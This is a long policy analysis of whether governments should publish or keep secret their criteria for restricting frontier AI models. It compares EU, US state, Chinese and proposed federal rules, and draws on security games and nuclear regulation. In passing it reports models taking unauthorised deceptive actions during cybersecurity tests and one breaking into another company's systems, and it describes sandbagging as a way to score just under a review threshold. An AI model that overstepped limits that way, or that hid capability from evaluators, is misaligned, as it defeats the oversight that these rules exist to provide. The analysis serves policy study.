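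The difference between a duty to publish and a successful records request matters more for later versions of the framework. Under a duty to publish, officials would have to release each new version before relying on it, and a small developer could read it without hiring a lawyer. After a successful records request, officials could replace the framework the next day and keep the new text secret until someone sued again.

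## AI laws and bills that state their criteria in public

Legislators who regulate frontier models have mostly published their criteria in the law itself. The European Union, California and China have such rules in force, New York's take effect in January 2027, and there are several proposals in Washington. These texts tend to be precise about which models they cover but much vaguer about when officials may stop a model.

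### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. For a common type of language model, it is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

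Article 52 sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
2. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has to substantiate this, and the Commission can reject the argument.
3. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.
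4. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.
5. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

A developer on the list must test its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A public code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The phrase "national security risk", which officials reportedly used at the White House briefing, is much less specific.

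The Act is less precise about withdrawal. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", with no numerical test. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer has protections that Anthropic lacked in June: the Commission must first state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

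The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so there is little experience by which to judge the procedure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would mainly delay other parts of the Act and leave the 10^25 figure unchanged.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The model in the example above would be covered by the EU's law but not by California's.

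Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that the bill would formalise practices many frontier developers already followed.

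New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, went further and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. The amended law has the same main thresholds as SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

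Neither state's law therefore gives officials the power to restrict access. The two laws show that a legislature can publish a workable trigger, but they do not specify when a model is too dangerous to release, which is harder to define.

### China's standard for generative AI services

China does require approval. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 a national standards committee published the tests, which became a national standard in 2025. The 2024 version is remarkably specific:

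- The company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.
- If more than 5% of a sample from a source of training data is illegal or harmful, the company can't use that source.

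However, the listed risks include content that undermines "core socialist values", and deciding whether a particular answer does so is a political judgement. Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed without being given a clear reason, asked its competitors what might have gone wrong, and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months. The authorities publish the names of registered services, but not the refusals or the reasons for them.

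The Chinese company knew the pass mark but still couldn't tell why it had failed. If the White House published its framework but gave no reasons for individual decisions, a developer could end up in the same position. Published numbers help only if it is reasonably clear what officials are counting and a company can see how they counted it.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that specifies when the US government may stop a model. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the bill grew out of a larger draft that Trahan supported because of Mythos's cyber capabilities.

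Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. This applies only if the model also gives help that isn't publicly available with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

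The procedure has four stages.

| Stage | What the Secretary must do | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional order | Give notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too imminent for that | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing | Show the developer all the information he relied on, and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order | The developer applies within 10 days, and he decides within 30 |
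| Final order | Set out the facts and main reasons in writing | 90 days, renewable with a new finding |
| Court review | Defend the final order before a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful | The court sets a schedule within 10 days |

Every order must also state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, describe how. Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June included neither. The duty to show the developer "all information" has no stated exception for classified evidence, so it goes further than any of the American court rulings on notice.

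This text would have changed the argument over whether Fable should be compared with weaker models. Under the bill, Anthropic could have argued that help already given by other models is publicly available. Officials could have pointed to another clause, which excuses information only if the public can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". The bill doesn't clearly settle who is right, but it would have given both sides the same wording to argue about.

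The bill also leaves some large gaps. The Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. A restriction as short as the June controls, which lasted 18 days, could therefore lapse without the public seeing it, although congressional committees would get a copy within three days. A developer also can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Until then, it can raise other objections only at a hearing run by the Secretary or an officer he designates. If no final order follows, the courts may never consider whether the evidence was good enough.

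The bill also does not require the Secretary to publish his technical methods. He must prepare an assessment that applies any methods he has already published, so he has a slight incentive not to publish any.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited such a risk could not send another letter like the one in June. But Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could try the same wording to stay outside the bill. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

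The largest companies would also have to hire licensed outside evaluators, who would report at least every six months and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Competent evaluators could easily disagree about that judgment. Developers would publish redacted versions of the reports, but the government's copies would be exempt from FOIA.

The bill has made slow progress. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. The bill was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17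 September.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices. The draft covers models above 10^25 operations and uses almost the same harm test as the FRONTIER Act, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is that Commerce would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Rijo reports that the first suspension would last 45 days.

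The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) relays an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

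Anthropic had lost two models to an unexplained letter four months earlier, so it is understandable that the company wants a judge involved. But a court might need days to hear evidence while a dangerous model stayed in use. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the company wanted courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI policy, includes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He replies that officials must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, through a formal process that the developer can quickly challenge in court.

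The draft also might not have prevented the June letter. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it doesn't replace export controls. If he is right, officials who expected to lose in court could send a letter instead, so the published criteria would bind only officials who chose to use them.

### A self-regulatory body

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. The White House was reportedly considering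 a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The article, whose three authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA, says the design could work but lists several unanswered questions. Companies that pay for their own evaluation might get lenient results, as happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The body's findings could be national security secrets, and its access to every unreleased model would make it a target for spies. The article recommends that industry not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

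The proposal leaves open whether the public would see those definitions. FINRA's rules are public, and it normally has to submit changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. A brokerage that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. An AI body that copied FINRA's industry funding but not these procedures would offer developers and customers little more than the current review does.

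### The rules compared

| Rule | Who sets the criteria | Published? | Who bears the burden of proof | Who hears appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with updates by the Commission | Yes, but the test for withdrawal is vague | The developer above 10^25 operations, the Commission below it | The EU's courts |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State legislators | Yes, but with no test for blocking a model | The state, when it seeks a penalty | State courts |
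| China's standard | A national standards committee | Yes, but not the reasons for decisions | The company | The standard has no appeal procedure |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress, with detailed rules from Commerce | The legal test, but not necessarily the technical methods | Commerce at the hearing, the developer in court | Commerce, then a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress | Yes | Commerce, before it can block a model | A federal court makes the first decision |
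| FINRA-style body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### The problem of ageing thresholds

Most of these rules begin with a measure of training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Critics object that a compute threshold soon goes out of date, and the evidence largely supports them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 27 months, in early 2029.

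Some models are more capable than their training compute would suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 its R1 model, built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's leading public model on mathematics and coding tests. Later that year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. Models can also perform better when they use more compute to work out an answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

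The FRONTIER Act handles threshold updates badly. Commerce would have to review the threshold at least every two years and account for more efficient algorithms, but it could only raise the number. Raising it makes sense when cheap chips let ordinary models exceed the threshold. But more efficient training lets dangerous models fall below it, and only a lower threshold would cover them. The emergency powers would not apply to such a model, and its developer would lose the bill's protections, though officials could still send that developer an export-control letter.

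The EU has a better way to keep its criteria current. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and it can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, but legislators have to enact them. Under Anthropic's draft, only another act of Congress could update the standards, which is a serious weakness in a bill that would also override state safety laws.

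Compute is still a useful trigger because it is easy to calculate. The 200-employee company from the earlier example could work out in an afternoon which laws cover it, but it might find that none do, even though its model could be used to attack water systems. A sensible rule would therefore use compute to decide which developers must report to the government, and a published description of dangerous abilities to decide which models, of any size, officials may restrict.

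The government's classified threshold has the advantage of measuring cyber ability directly, but secret tests become outdated too. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that benchmarks "saturate", meaning that models score too highly for the results to distinguish them. Outsiders can show by calculation that a public compute threshold is out of date, but they can't do the same for the NSA's benchmark.

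## What publishing the criteria could give away

The NSA's benchmark measures cyber ability directly, so its tests probably resemble real attacks. That gives officials a better reason for secrecy than a legislator would have for hiding a compute threshold such as 10^25 operations, which wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. According to Mitchell, officials and their supporters defended the secrecy in August by citing national security and saying the framework was still evolving. The national security argument matters more, because a public rule can be dated and revised as the framework changes.

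### The case for secrecy

By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A benchmark needs very hard problems to distinguish such a model from a weaker one, and the most realistic problems are real flaws in real software. Some may have no patch yet, and the NSA may know about others only through spying. If officials published these flaws, attackers could exploit them and foreign intelligence services would learn what the NSA had discovered.

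Officials who withhold too much can release more later, but they can't take back a document that a foreign government has copied. An adversary can also combine details that are harmless on their own. American courts call this argument the mosaic theory and often accept it.

A Semafor columnist adds that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. The columnist thinks this head start could have strategic value for both cyberattack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

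Developers pose a different problem, because they have a financial reason to avoid a review that could delay a launch. Altogether, publication could do six kinds of harm:

- a developer tunes a model to score just under the threshold;
- an adversary learns which capabilities worry officials;
- test items leak into training data;
- intelligence sources are exposed;
- a list of trusted partners becomes a list of targets;
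- attackers learn about unpatched flaws.

Critics of the secrecy accept that some details may need to stay confidential. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark" but none to hide how the programme works. Londoño would withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but considers the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria relatively safe to publish.

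The two sides therefore disagree mainly about particular items. Judges also want officials to be specific. In a 2025 ruling excerpted in the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a court criticised an intelligence office for using "identical boilerplate language" without explaining the harm from releasing each document.

### Commitment and secrecy in security games

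Researchers study the choice between openness and secrecy with security games, in which a defender has too few guards for all its targets and an attacker chooses one target. In the standard version, the defender commits to a public policy, such as guarding each of two airport terminals on half of all days, chosen at random. The attacker knows the policy but not where the guards are on a given day. Under these assumptions, the defender never does worse by announcing its policy. In related models called inspection games, an inspector checks whether others obey a rule, and does better by revealing the inspection strategy first.

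Police forces still use plain clothes and unmarked cars. To explain why, Guo, An and colleagues model a defender that can hide some of its guards (*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, 2017). In their example, a small police station protects three districts. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker gains 12 from hitting district A or B and 2 from hitting C, but nothing if the district has a patrol. The police lose whatever the attacker gains.

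| Police policy | Result with one patrol | Result with two patrols | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal every patrol | −6 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| Hide the second patrol | −6 | 0 | −3 |

If the police reveal everything, a single patrol splits its time equally between A and B, so the attacker expects 12 × 1/2 = 6. Two patrols cover A and B for seven-eighths of the time each and C for a quarter of the time, so the attacker expects 1.5 in every district.

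Suppose the second patrol wears plain clothes. The attacker always sees one patrol, so they can't tell which kind of day it is. When the police have two patrols, they always guard A and B and leave C open. The attacker still chooses A or B, because an attack there is worth 3 on average over both kinds of day, while one on C is worth only 2. The attack always fails on days with two patrols.

Secrecy can lose its advantage when the two sides' interests are less directly opposed. Suppose the police gain 8 by catching someone in C. Under the public policy, all three districts are equally attractive to the attacker, and by assumption he picks the one the police prefer. He goes to C, and the police expect 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5 on days with two patrols, compared with 0 under secrecy.

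Guo and colleagues also simulated random games with 20 targets. They varied how closely the attacker's gains matched the defender's losses, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a zero-sum game, where each side gains exactly what the other loses). Secrecy gave the defender a better average result only above about 0.93. They think most real security problems are close to zero-sum, so this range is important.

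The result also depends on what the attacker can find out. He can't detect the hidden patrol, but he knows which districts the police protect and how likely they are to have a second patrol. The police are hiding how strong they are, and the model gives them no reason to hide the law against burglary.

A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into American networks is close to a zero-sum opponent, so it makes sense for officials to hide which attacks they can detect. Developers and the government disagree about delays, but both lose if a model helps someone shut down a hospital. A public rule with unpredictable checks therefore probably works better with developers than a secret one.

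Officials should also plan for leaks. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that, under a fairly natural condition on how guards can cover targets, the defender's best policy to announce is also sound if the attacker never sees it. A defender who doesn't know whether a rule will leak can therefore design it as if attackers will see it.

### Developers who aim below the threshold

If the published threshold is 70 points, a developer might make sure its model scores 69. Public thresholds have this effect elsewhere. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many firms just below that size.

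For an AI model, the harm depends on how the developer reaches a score of 69. The developer may actually make the model worse at attacking software, for example by leaving some material out of its training. The rule has then worked, provided the score is a good measure of danger. The harm arises if the model scores 69 on the test but is capable enough in use to deserve an 80.

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms on a test or its developer makes it underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that leading models of the time could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on others.

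Publishing the exact threshold would make cheating harder to detect. Developers already know from the executive order that a high cyber score leads to review, so they can cheat without knowing the number. But suppose the threshold is 70 and a model would honestly score 72. A developer that knows the threshold has to hide only three points, which might pass for ordinary variation between test runs. A developer that knows only that the threshold is between 50 and 90 has to hide more than 22 points to be safe, and a gap that large may look suspicious beside the model's other results. This is a good reason to keep the exact number secret.

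However, a secret threshold offers less protection against large developers than against anyone else. They can ask whether a model is covered, and officials may share the model's results with them. A company that submits several models can work out roughly where the threshold is. The Next Web reads the order as allowing officials to tell developers the threshold where appropriate. The companies with the most reason to tune a model to the threshold may therefore know more about it than outside researchers do.

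Officials can also deter cheating by auditing developers at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains g = $20 million by underreporting its model's ability and avoiding a delay. Officials audit it with probability p = 15%, and it loses L = $200 million if they catch it. The expected penalty is pL = 0.15 × $200 million = $30 million, which is more than the gain, so the developer should expect to lose money by cheating.

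Whether or not the threshold is secret, the audits deter a developer that cares only about money when pL > g. With these figures, the audit rate has to exceed g/L = 10%. If an audit detects only half of all cheating, the rate has to exceed 20%. If a delay would cost the developer $300 million, even certain detection wouldn't deter it, and officials would need a larger penalty.

Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows that officials do need to hide the details of their tests. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only during the test. This worked because the laboratory routine was public and predictable. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and could tell that they were far over the limit, because the limit was public too. Volkswagen eventually paid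 tens of billions of dollars, so L was enormous, but the company probably thought that p was very small.

Random audits would be hard to add to the present scheme because the executive order sets no penalty for underreporting. A developer that underreports risks only damage to its reputation and possible action under export law. Developers can also avoid the test by not submitting their models. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't solve either problem.

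### Test items, risk categories and results

The case for secrecy is strongest for test items. Even harmless ones lose their value after publication, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the answers can repeat them without having the ability being tested. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large public set of test questions, in GPT-4's training data. A leak can make a model look more dangerous than it is, or let a dishonest developer train it to fail those particular items.

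Items based on real flaws are much more dangerous to publish. In April 2017 a group known as the Shadow Brokers published attack tools widely believed to come from the NSA. A month later, attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware, which infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had already released a patch. The episode supports keeping such items secret, but it also shows that the NSA can't guarantee they will stay secret.

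A government can publish its criteria while keeping secret the cases it applies them to. In November 2017, the first Trump administration published the criteria for deciding whether the government reports a software flaw it has found or keeps it for its own use. The document lists the agencies involved and the considerations they weigh, but doesn't identify any flaws.

Broad risk categories reveal little. The White House order already refers to "advanced cyber capabilities", and the EU publishes a list of four risks. But if officials suddenly added a narrow category, such as attacks on satellite links, a foreign government might infer that a new model was good at such attacks or that American satellites were vulnerable.

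The general type of test is also fairly safe to publish. Developers already describe their own cyber tests when they release models, and an attacker gains little from knowing that the NSA asks a model to break into a simulated network. A complete list of techniques would be riskier because it would show which ones officials don't test.

The danger of publishing results depends mostly on timing. In June, officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Mahasenan (2026) reports in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that officials argued some findings could expose sensitive information about frontier systems.

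That argument is convincing when a result describes an unfixed jailbreak in a model already on sale, or an unpatched flaw in a named program. It is much weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. It also doesn't justify withholding a general score or a description of how a model misbehaved.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published results of the latter kind. According to Nolan, it disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, which attackers already knew how to do.

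### Trusted partners as targets

According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, in spring 2026 Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations, and the White House opposed its plan to add another 70. The White House cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Each additional partner also gives attackers another place to steal access from. That risk exists even if the partners' names are secret, but a public list would help an attacker look for the one with the weakest security.

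Publishing the list would probably add more risk for a rural utility than for a large software company, which attackers already target constantly. The list might also suggest that a partner was still looking for flaws in its own systems. Bot Mutiny reports that in the FOIA case, the government instead stressed that the names came from confidential customer lists.

Publishing the criteria for choosing partners reveals much less than publishing the partners' names. Suppose one criterion is "operates a water system that serves more than 100,000 people". That describes hundreds of American utilities, and an attacker can find them but won't know which ones have the model. An applicant might exaggerate its role to meet the criterion, but officials can check its claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing criteria like this,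 based on what a partner does.

### Disclosures and their risks

The ratings below are judgements about how much harm a disclosure would add to what adversaries and developers already know.

| Disclosure | Main harm | How serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the review | None of the six | None, since the executive order states it |
| Risk categories | Adversaries learn what worries officials | Low for broad categories, moderate for narrow ones |
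| Type of test | Adversaries learn what officials can measure | Low for a general description, higher for a full list of techniques |
| Exact threshold | Developers hide just enough ability to avoid review | Moderate, and lower if officials run effective audits |
| Test items | Leaks into training data, exposed sources, unpatched flaws | High for all items, very high for real flaws |
| Results | Attackers learn about unpatched flaws or weak safeguards | High before a fix, usually low afterwards |
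| Partner criteria | Attackers can narrow down the likely targets | Low if the criteria describe broad functions |
| Partner names | Attackers get a list of targets | Moderate, and higher for small organisations |

### What secrecy costs security

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what will get a model into trouble. If developers knew that the NSA tested models on simulated power networks, they could run similar tests months before launch, while they could still change the training. The government reportedly wants to see models as close to release as possible, so developers could often find a danger before the NSA does.

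Knowing what a test covers lets people prepare for it, but not memorise the answers. A learner driver, for example, knows that the driving test includes parking and roundabouts, but not which route the examiner will choose.

The test may also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The NSA has missed a serious error in a secret design before. In 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which used a classified NSA cipher and gave officials a way to read encrypted messages. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a device based on the same system and found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. He needed to know how the rest of the system worked, but he didn't need to see the classified cipher.

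Test environments can fail too. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test after a contractor, Irregular, misconfigured the environment. According to Nolan, Irregular said the mistake was the same type Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Other testers could learn from these incidents because the companies disclosed them. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, outside researchers might never hear about it.

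Companies that use a model after its review also need to know what the review covered. Londoño argues that a credible evaluation helps them tell whether a failure comes from their own setup or from an unforeseeable problem with the model. If the criteria are secret, a hospital might assume that officials had tested a model for a danger the officials never considered, and take fewer precautions of its own.

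Secrecy may even reduce the number of models that officials can test. CAISI's public reports rewarded developers for cooperating by showing customers that the government had examined their models. Mahasenan notes that ending the reports may reduce this benefit. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that sees too little benefit can withhold its model from the government until release.

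## How to publish a rule and withhold its sensitive details

The US government already has public rules with secret parts. One describes the kind of attack a nuclear power plant must be able to withstand, and another governs whether agencies reveal the software flaws they find. Both have been in place long enough to show how well such rules work and how officials can avoid following them.

### The attack that nuclear plants must withstand

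A nuclear plant's guards can't prepare for every imaginable attack, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells operators which threat to prepare for, called the design basis threat. Operators need the details to plan their defences, but an attacker who had them could bring more people or a bigger bomb than the plant had prepared for.

The public version is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It describes attackers who:

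- are well trained, know which equipment to target and are willing to die;
- may have help from an insider, who might pass on information or disable the alarms;
- carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers;
- can come by land or water, in one group or several, through one entrance or many;
- may also use a vehicle bomb, a boat bomb or a cyberattack.

The regulation gives no numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that specifics such as weapons and ammunition are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with a clearance and a need to know can read. The commission can update these documents after reviewing the latest intelligence, without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text. To require plants to withstand a new kind of attack, such as a hijacked airliner, it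 would have to amend the regulation in public.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission at first raised the requirements through unpublished orders. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and a Californian group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued because the commission had changed the rule without the required public procedure. The case ended when the commission agreed to carry out that procedure.

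That procedure drew 919 comments. Some people called it a "secret rulemaking", because the commission could still change the hidden details without telling anyone. The commission replied that the public could argue about how many attackers a plant should withstand without knowing the current figure. People had done so, and several wanted a number comparable to the 19 hijackers of 2001.

The comments also exposed a badly drafted phrase. The proposed text described attackers who could operate "as one or more teams", and critics pointed out that a plant might read this as a choice and prepare only for the easier option. The commission didn't quite accept the criticism, but it rewrote the passage to require a defence against every combination. If the phrase had been in a secret document, most of its outside readers would have been plant operators, who had little reason to complain about a loophole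 that saved them money.

The commission is less convincing when it describes the secret documents as guidance that nobody can legally enforce. An operator that ignored the secret figures would presumably struggle to get its security plan approved, so in practice it probably has to follow them. Industry groups wanted the commission to make the documents part of the regulation, so that operators would have a say in any changes. The commission refused, partly because it might then have had to disclose them.

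### The court challenge over air attacks

The two groups, joined by New York State, went back to court because the final rule left out attacks from the air. The commission had included only threats that a private security force could "reasonably be expected to defend" against, and it considered aircraft a matter for the military and other agencies. The challengers also argued that the commission had improperly relied on information the public couldn't see.

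In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule. On secrecy, the judges unanimously held that the commission could rely on undisclosed security information when it wrote the rule, because a federal law on atomic energy specifically lets it withhold such information.

Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on air attacks. The commission had said its own engineering studies confirmed that a crash was unlikely to both damage a reactor's core and release dangerous radiation. Thomas objected that every study available in the court record contradicted this. According to one of those studies, even a light aircraft could cause a meltdown if it hit a plant's control building.

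Citizens could see that aircraft were missing from the public list of threats and take the question to court. But they couldn't check the commission's reason for leaving aircraft out, because the studies it relied on were secret. Somebody independent needed to read them, and the published rule didn't provide for that.

AI officials could copy this structure, but they have no equivalent of the atomic energy law, so they would have to classify the secret part properly, paragraph by paragraph. They would also have to hide the exact threshold from AI developers, who could otherwise tune their models to score just below it, whereas plant operators can read the secret details of their rules. The public part of an AI rule would therefore matter more, because the company that has to comply could read only that part.

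### The process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws

When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, which protects the software's users, or keep the flaw secret and use it for hacking. Since 2010, agencies have been supposed to make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

The government kept the process itself secret until 2014, so outsiders couldn't complain when agencies didn't follow it. Most agencies ignored it for the first few years, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that only the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it knew about, and not in the way the process's charter required.

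A lawsuit brought the charter into the open in 2016, and the first Trump administration published a revised one in November 2017. The White House said at the time that accountability was important to "establish confidence in those served by it". The procedure has five steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
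3. They have five business days to explain how each choice would affect their work.
4. If they can't agree, a board of agencies votes.
5. If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

The board includes the departments of State and Commerce as well as agencies that hack. The charter lists the questions they should consider, such as how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.

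Congress later required reporting under section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The intelligence committees get a classified annual count of the flaws that agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. The public gets only the number of flaws the government disclosed and the number of those it knows have been patched.

The first published count of disclosed flaws, the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, fits on one page and reached the public through Senator Ron Wyden. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had kept secret in earlier years. The number patched was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Zero Day reported in early 2025 that this was the only count available, although the law had required counts since 2018.

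The figure of 39 disclosed flaws is hard to interpret without the number the government kept. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, they reviewed at most 43 and kept no more than four. But if they reviewed, say, 200, they disclosed only about a fifth.

Critics also object that agencies don't have to submit flaws they bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want to fix it. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable, doubts that the board can weigh the risks reliably, since even Microsoft struggles to trace everywhere people use its code.

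Only the reporting duties are in statute. A president can rewrite the rest, although agencies must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they choose flaws for review. The charter is still a useful model for AI, more so than the reports. A count of AI restrictions should include the models that officials reviewed and cleared, and the applicants they turned down.

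### Five ways to limit secrecy

Officials can combine a public rule with several devices that hide some details and expose others.

| Device | What outsiders learn | What it protects | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified annex | The rule, and the fact that part of it is secret | Exact values, methods and sources | Officials move ordinary rules into the annex |
| Aggregate statistics | How often officials act, and with what results | The details of individual cases | The figures omit the total, or are so small that they identify a case |
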